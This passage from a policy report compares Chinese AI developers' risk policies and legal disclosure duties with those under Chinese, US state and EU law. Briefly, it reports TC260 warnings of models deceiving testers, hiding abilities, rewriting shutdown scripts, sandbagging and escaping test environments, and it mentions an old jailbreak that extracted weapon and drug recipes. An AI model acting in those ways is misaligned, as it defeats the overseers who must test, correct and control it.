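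DeepSeek can also raise the L2 threshold itself. If its current model is the strongest open one, its next model has to match or beat it to reach L2. Each release that improves on the last would then need a red-line analysis, which is how the policy should work. The strict L3 rules may apply less often, because DeepSeek estimates that its best model trails the frontier on reasoning. If the same is true in the four risk areas, most of its models will be at L1 or L2.

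Absolute thresholds avoid this problem because a dangerous ability remains above the threshold whatever competitors do. But it is difficult to test whether a model could really help a beginner make a weapon, and two developers may interpret the same threshold differently. A developer can also rewrite its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

The American policies also depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly. Anthropic's decision about pausing now depends on its lead over competitors. The example on METR's site requires protecting unreleased weights from theft only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model. This relative threshold makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model that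 is worse than one anyone can download.

DeepSeek and the American companies both consider competitors in their policies, but at different stages. The American companies start with a fixed danger and may relax their response because of competition. DeepSeek looks at the competition first, and considers its red lines only if the model is strong enough.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

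They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published frameworks by the deadline and xAI had published a draft, but Zhipu had not. The rest of the pledge is harder to check, because it allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. A published framework also does not prove that a company follows it.

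Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to whether it has a risk policy. DeepSeek did not sign, but its December 2026 policy contains most of what signatories agreed to, including named risks, safeguards and conditions under which it will not release a model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models with red teams, set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. The pledge came as Chinese firms were catching up quickly with US developers. The following month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

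The Chinese pledge overlaps with the Seoul one on testing but is weaker on disclosure, because it set no date by which each firm had to publish a framework. DeepSeek released R1 a month after signing and published its main safety results for the model eight months later. This is hard to call a clear breach, since the pledge had no deadline, but it suggests that the pledge did not make DeepSeek publish its results in time for the release. SemiAnalysis also found that Chinese firms rarely publish test results, which is consistent with that reading.

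Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025, is a template rather than a pledge. It does not require any company to disclose anything, and it has no list of signatories. It distinguishes red lines, which a developer must not cross, from yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The best evidence that the framework has had an effect is that DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 in its policy. That reference also gives outsiders a public text to compare with DeepSeek's red lines.

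### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

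These steps could improve safety without the public learning anything. An auditor might find that a company had skipped a test and report it to the board, which could correct the problem in private. For the accord to make the companies more transparent, they or their auditors would have to publish at least the main findings. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether each company had appointed an auditor and formed a committee, but this would not show how much the auditor was allowed to see.

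Still, unlike the Seoul and Chinese pledges, the accord involves an outside party that should be able to look at internal records. An auditor with proper access could check the kind of undisclosed safety margin that DeepSeek's policy relies on. DeepSeek does use outside testers, as Concordia AI's work shows, but testing the model can't establish whether the company followed its own procedure before releasing it.

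### Limits on cyber abilities

In 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot went beyond general promises and announced changes to particular models. *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, a November Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes their recent models as weaker at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had filtered attack material out of Qwen4-Max's training data.

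Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become able to do real harm. His statement is a reason to expect similar limits on later models. But a change to one model does not commit the company to a threshold or to any action next time, so it is not a risk policy.

The changes may not have been entirely voluntary either. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A firm that sells its models abroad would have a commercial reason to weaken their offensive abilities and announce the change. The limits are therefore weaker evidence of how much the firms would do without state pressure, though they are no less useful.

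To show how much a restriction achieved, a developer would need to publish scores from before and after it. Outsiders usually get only the finished model. They can measure its remaining ability, which matters most to a possible victim, and compare that with the ability of the developer's previous model. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

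Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. It released them roughly when it had promised to, which is some evidence that the company keeps its word on release dates.

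## What Chinese law requires firms to file and to publish

Since 2022, companies running chatbots in mainland China have had to assess their services, file documents with the state and tell users some basic facts. DeepSeek could decide for itself whether to publish a risk policy, but it has much less choice about following these rules. Most of the information companies produce under the rules goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the public sees only a small part of it.

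### One chatbot from training to launch

The table lists the main duties a company in Hangzhou would have if it trained a language model and wanted to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

| Stage | Duty | Authority | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Use lawful data and keep records of its origin | CAC and other departments | Inspectors |
| Before launch | Assess the service's security and file the service | CAC and its provincial offices | Officials see the documents, the public a list entry |
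| Around launch | File the algorithm | CAC | Officials see the whole filing, the public a summary |
| Launch | Tell users what the service is for, its limits and roughly how it works | CAC | Everyone |
| Every answer | Label the content as AI-generated | CAC and other departments | Everyone, though part of the label is hidden in the file |
| After launch | Explain data and algorithms on request | CAC and other departments | Inspectors, who must keep it confidential |

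A company has few filing or publication duties while it is only doing research, because the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Once it launches such a service, it has to show that its training data came from lawful sources, so it needs to keep records of those sources from the start.

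A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what those records should contain. According to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the English translation of the standard, the company has to sample each data source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use the source. It has to sample again after collection. The company also needs collection records for data it gathers itself, contracts for data it buys and permission for data its users typed in. An assessor checks at least 1,000 items of self-collected data for details such as a timestamp and a source, and checks 100 items for material whose owners had told others not to collect it.

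If DeepSeek follows this standard, it has the records to answer many of the data questions on which it scored zero in the Stanford transparency index. It must show these records to an assessor but does not have to publish them.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a company to assess a service's security before launch if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category broad enough to include a general chatbot open to the public. An earlier version, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, explicitly required the company to submit the assessment to the CAC before offering the product. The final text refers to existing state provisions instead.

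The CAC also dropped a harsher requirement from that draft, that companies ensure all their training data and outputs were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The Carnegie Endowment calls this "effectively impossible". Scholars had objected publicly, and large companies, above all Baidu, had lobbied quietly against it. The final version makes the requirement achievable by requiring providers only to take effective measures to improve these qualities in their data.

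The algorithm filing is older than the rules on chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists three overlapping sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The CAC created the algorithm registry under the recommendation rules of March 2022, which cover programs that choose which posts or products people see. Its deep-synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, extended the filing duty to algorithms that generate or alter text, images and sound. A company has ten working days from the start of the service to file its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. In practice, the CAC treats the filing for a generative AI service as a separate procedure.

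Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require companies to label what their chatbots produce from launch, and DeepSeek notified its users at the time. Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025) describes a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated", and a hidden one in the file's technical data. According to TechNave's *DeepSeek makes labels compulsory for Gen-AI content*, the hidden label contains the type of content, the company that produced it and an ID number, and users may not remove or forge either label. The labels help people recognise an AI-generated picture and help officials trace it to a service, but they do not show how the company built or tested the model.

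Officials can inspect a service at any time after launch. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and to provide technical help. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. This makes it safer for a company to be frank with them, but it also means that an inspection normally adds nothing to the public record. A company that breaks the rules can receive a warning or an order to correct the problem, and in serious cases has to suspend the service.

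### The public registry and DeepSeek's own explanation

The CAC regularly publishes lists of companies' filings. An entry for a deep-synthesis algorithm gives its name, the company, the product, the main purpose and a filing number. The company's published summary adds a short account of the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs and where the company uses it. An entry for a generative service gives little more than the model's name, the company, the province and the date.

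From entries like these for DeepSeek's chatbot or Alibaba's Qwen, a reader can learn:

- which legal entity is responsible for the service
- which product the filing covers and what it is for
- that the company completed the filing, and roughly when

The entries are useful for checking whether a service is operating legally in China, but they have no field for the training data, the training compute or the security assessment score. They also tend to name a product or a model family, so a reader often can't tell whether the company filed again after a major upgrade. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its in-house assessment after important updates, but the public does not see whether the company repeated it.

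DeepSeek gives users somewhat more information in its general explanation of its models, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. The company says the page is meant to protect users' "right to know and control" and to reduce the risks of improper use.

Section 6.2 of the national standard is the rule most likely to have prompted the page. It requires chatbot providers to disclose "summary information on the models, algorithms, and other components" where users can easily find it, along with the limits of the service and the personal data it collects. DeepSeek's page matches that description closely, and DeepSeek knew of the requirement because it helped draft the standard. The match doesn't prove that section 6.2 prompted the page, because the 2022 rules already required companies to publish the basic principles and main mechanisms of recommendation algorithms, and the Interim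 Measures contain a general duty to make services more transparent. DeepSeek may have written one page with all three in mind.

Whichever rule applied, a company can satisfy it with very general statements. In passages that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek divides its data into publicly available information from the internet and licensed data from third-party providers, a description nearly every large developer could give. DeepSeek's technical reports include token counts and GPU-hours, which is far more than the rule requires, so the law explains very little of what DeepSeek tells engineers about its models.

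### How the national standard tests a chatbot

The standard comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 the committee published an earlier version, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The state issued the final version in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it.

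The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company that departs from it does not automatically break the law. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, points out that such a standard becomes mandatory in practice when regulators rely on it. That is probably true here, because the standard's introduction says it supports the filing and registration of services.

The standard's appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. To test for them, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with minimum numbers for the first two groups. The totals in the fourth column are calculated from the standard's minimums.

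| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | None set |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | None set |
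| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | |

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. Political content gets heavy weight, because each risk in the first group needs twice as many keywords as a form of discrimination. That group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, pornography, violence and false information.

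The standard requires at least 90% of the answers in the sample to be free of all 31 risks. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the sample is 1,000 questions, and a second test has 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%. These sample sizes are less certain than the 90% because they come from a page that sells compliance services.

A chatbot can have a high overall pass rate and still fail every question on one subject. If a company has 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The chatbot could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% by passing the rest. The Interim Measures directly prohibit such answers, but the test would not prevent the launch.

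The company needs a second bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, with at least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore can't pass simply by refusing to discuss politics. To do well on both banks, a model has to give acceptable answers about these subjects while refusing prohibited questions. This takes a good deal of work that developers outside China mostly don't have to do.

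None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability as this report uses the term. The list does not cover whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, help design a pathogen or resist being shut down. The test could catch some dangerous answers, since a bomb recipe might count as promoting terrorism or as other illegal content. The standard also includes instructions for companies to check their models for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. But a model could have a dangerous capability that nobody had measured and still pass every question in the bank by refusing to use it.

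The standard also does not require the company to publish its score, so two services that scored 91% and 99% would look the same in the registry. The translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, say it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fast Chinese companies replace their models.

### Services at home and weights abroad

The Interim Measures regulate services that use generative AI to produce content for the public in mainland China, whether through a website, an app or an API. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service. A Beijing laboratory that trained a model, uploaded the weights to a foreign website and ran no chatbot in mainland China would have a good argument that it did not have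 to submit a security assessment to the CAC.

DeepSeek and Alibaba run chatbots in China, so they can't avoid the assessment altogether. Its result would also be useful to people who download the weights, because the standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's original output, before any further processing. That output is closer to what a downloaded copy produces than the filtered service's output is. However, the result is not public, and it would no longer apply to a model that someone had modified to stop refusing.

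Under Chinese law, a company that builds a public chatbot in Shanghai on downloaded Qwen weights becomes a provider and has to do its own assessment, but a company that does the same in São Paulo for Brazilian customers does not. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked in China, but this protects only users there. Chinese officials may therefore have extensive information about a Chinese model while its users abroad have only the model card, unless the law where they live requires more.

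### The Cybersecurity Law and the Governance Framework

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules but does not itself require developers to publish anything. The amendments also raised fines, which affects chatbot providers because the Interim Measures refer to this law for penalties.

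In September 2026, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, a much broader document on AI risks that covers several dangers missing from the chatbot standard. It warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it or hide its real abilities. It refers to industry reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems.

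TC260 also describes the weaknesses of safeguards in both closed and open models, more plainly than is usual for a body guided by a state regulator. It criticises the safeguards of closed models because the developer designs them alone, the rules are opaque and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. It warns that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models, and that the developer can't repair every copy.

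The framework is not binding, so a developer that never tested for deception would not break any law by ignoring it. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the website of the state news agency Xinhua, describes the framework's purpose as building consensus and improving the ability to prevent risks. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said it sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

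The framework may still shape later rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about the previous version, called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, expects the framework to lead to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to changes in company practice. The chatbot standard took 21 months to go from its February 2024 forerunner to a national standard in force. That forerunner already contained exact tests, which the warnings about deception do not yet have, so a standard on deception might well take longer.

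OhmyNews also stresses how broadly the framework defines risk. The framework includes threats to ideological security, the loss of cultural diversity and foreign export controls alongside loss of control. A company could therefore report a great deal about "AI safety" under the framework while saying little about the dangers that Western system cards focus on.

Binding rules may come sooner for agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the CAC, the state's economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy in May 2026 that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and should tell users about decisions agents make on their own. China has also begun to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety. If the standard requires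 tests, it could give the state its first regular results on loss of control, though whether the public would see them depends on the final text.

### The export draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry took comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). A month after the announcement, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the list as a draft. By the firm's count, it would ban exports of six AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

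One requirement has applied since the day of the announcement. A company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it transfers any of the listed technologies abroad, licenses them for use there or passes control of them to a foreign owner. It must report the recipient, the technology, its intended use and the value of the deal. ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), found no earlier revision of the list that came with interim registration, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

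For large models, the draft covers the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for training the model or running it faster. According to ChinaTalk, a model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure

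ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This report calculates, using the same rule of thumb as for V3, that pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The parameter threshold matters more, because mixture-of-experts models need little compute for their size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max exceed it with 2.4 trillion parameters each, while DeepSeek's V4 is below it at 1.6 trillion. The top-ten criterion is hard to apply, since ranking bodies disagree and the draft does not specify which one to use.

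A model can also fall under the draft because of its training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". They would not need the licence if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the model met further conditions, or if the important data was legally available to the public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead presents important data and model size as parts of a single test. The law firm's version is more likely to be right because it goes through the entries one by one. If it is, companies will need to know fairly precisely what their training data contains, and the state will have a new reason to ask them for that information.

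The ministry has tried not to discourage open releases. In 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, and that technology already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as exporting it, but letting foreign customers use it through an API, an app or a website would not.

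Under these terms, Alibaba would not need a licence to keep selling access to Qwen4-Max to customers anywhere. It could also leave the weights of Qwen3.8-Max online, because they are already public. If it later released the weights of Qwen4-Max, it would need the automatic licence, and so would have to tell the ministry first.

It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register for its latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the parameter threshold. Moonshot announced the model during the interim period, eight days after registration began, and promised to release the weights in early November. The ministry's list of cases includes licensing technology for use abroad but not giving it away to everyone. However, ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

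The draft may also affect technical reports, because it covers architecture and training methods, which DeepSeek describes in its papers. It exempts methods that are already published and automatically licenses open model releases, but neither provision clearly covers a new paper about a large closed model. If the final list leaves this unclear, cautious companies could publish less, reducing the kind of disclosure in which Chinese firms have been strongest.

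### Are Chinese firms the most regulated?

Lingua Sinica quotes a scientist who told *Nature* that DeepSeek comes from "the most regulated [AI company] in the world". A good deal of evidence supports this. A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China must assess and file it, label its output, monitor its users and open its records to inspectors, and the state can suspend the service. The Straits Times says the industry faces strict content controls and a licensing regime. Companies must also register some exports, so officials probably know more about DeepSeek and Alibaba than any outsider does.

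The opposing view is that most of this regulation concerns what chatbots say and what people do with them. The Carnegie Endowment traces this focus to 2020 to 2022, when the CAC wrote the recommendation and deep-synthesis rules and made content control the main priority of Chinese AI policy. In late 2025, Lingua Sinica's researchers got dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's chatbot, and recipes for anthrax, napalm and fentanyl from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a jailbreak that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. These results show that two heavily regulated companies had left an old and simple weakness open, though a few successful prompts don't measure how often a safeguard fails.

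Both views can be right, because one is about how many rules there are and the other is about what they cover. But they lead to different expectations about the documents that the public can't see. A company that followed the published standard when preparing its filing would give the CAC results on political content, discrimination and privacy, and could leave out biological risks and loss of control entirely. The standard therefore gives little reason to think that the CAC has a file on whether DeepSeek's models could help to build a weapon, as someone might assume on hearing that the company is highly regulated.

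Officials may have asked for more than the standard requires, as the Interim Measures allow them to. They are clearly paying more attention to capability than they did in 2023. The export draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence for technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. But these rules control who may receive a technology, and the registration form mainly covers the buyer, the use and the price, so a company can complete it without having run any safety tests.

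## What United States and European law requires, and whether it reaches Chinese firms

People in California and France can use DeepSeek's chatbot and download Alibaba's models, so both companies may have legal duties outside China. In the United States, these duties come mainly from the states, because there is still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The European Union has a single law, the AI Act. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP in the three states and 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, and several recent Chinese models seem to fall between the two.

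### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

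SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can therefore comply with the law without disclosing anything about bias or the sources of its training data.

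Large developers have to publish a framework, essentially a risk policy. It must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but it violates the law if it breaks its framework. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to explain the change publicly if the promise was in its framework.

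A frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large one also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this. For models above the threshold, the law requires the kind of timely result that SemiAnalysis rarely found in China, but it sets no minimum number of tests and the summary can be short.

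Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a model gave useful advice on a pathogen during a test, for example, the developer could leave out the questions and answers, but readers should still be able to see that something was missing.

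California receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

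The definition of an incident is narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the break-in caused catastrophic damage or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, or a manager with authority to investigate, about a serious danger or a violation. This protection could be the law's best check on published test results, because these employees may know about tests that the company left out.

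Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. Bad publicity may deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue more than these penalties do.

A separate California law on training data may be more relevant to Chinese firms. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a duty to post documentation about the training data of generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. The description includes no compute or revenue threshold. If that is right, the law would cover DeepSeek's chatbot whatever the company's size, though the general account of training data on DeepSeek's website might not be detailed enough to comply.

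### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, because she thought the bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in 2026 brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

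Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
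| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Main public documents | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and a state list of developers | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

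The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53, including the grounds for redaction, but leaves out its whistleblower protections. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only those who own 50% or more. If the law applied to DeepSeek, the company would have to name Liang Wenfeng and any other shareholder with at least 5%, while Alibaba might have nobody to name. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the act is unclear on whether the public will see their owners. A developer that fails to file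 can be fined $1,000 a day.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it to copy them. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

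If the auditor finds that a developer skipped a test it claimed to have run, the public should therefore see at least a redacted account. But the audit measures compliance, so a developer that sets a lax threshold for biological risk could pass by keeping to it.

An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains whistleblower protections much like California's. The final act defines the same group of employees and keeps their reports out of public records, so it probably includes the protections too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

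### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had not used its power to override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. EPIC,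 a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws in this way, and the courts have not settled the question.

States may also weaken their laws before a court rules on them. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder version while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

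The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their draft in June. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules that protect people more than the federal law does. If her proposal were adopted, the Illinois audits would have a good chance of surviving.

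Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would change little for Chinese firms at first, because it has the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. "General-purpose model" is close in meaning to foundation model. Article 53 of the act gives its provider, usually the developer, four duties:

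- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

The first two duties produce little public information. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the act, only encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation. Under the Code, companies that build on a model can request further information and normally get an answer within 14 days. The AI Office must give a legal basis for its own requests and keep trade secrets confidential.

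The training summary is the main public document. The Commission's template covers the large public datasets a developer used and the web domains from which it collected the most content. A completed summary for DeepSeek's V4 would therefore include several details missing from the model's technical report.

The act partly exempts open-source models, meaning those whose licence lets people use, modify and distribute them freely and whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Their developers do not have to write the technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish the summary of their training data.

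The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

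These duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. V4, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max came out later and get no such delay.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

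### The Code of Practice

A developer can sign the Code to help show that it complies with the AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies to those with systemic risk.

The Code's safety chapter requires a signatory to write a risk framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The signatory has to publish summaries of the framework and the model reports only "as necessary". The EU can therefore hold detailed safety results that the public never sees, as can happen with a filing in China. Unlike the Chinese chatbot standard, the Code requires signatories to analyse severe risks from a model's capabilities.

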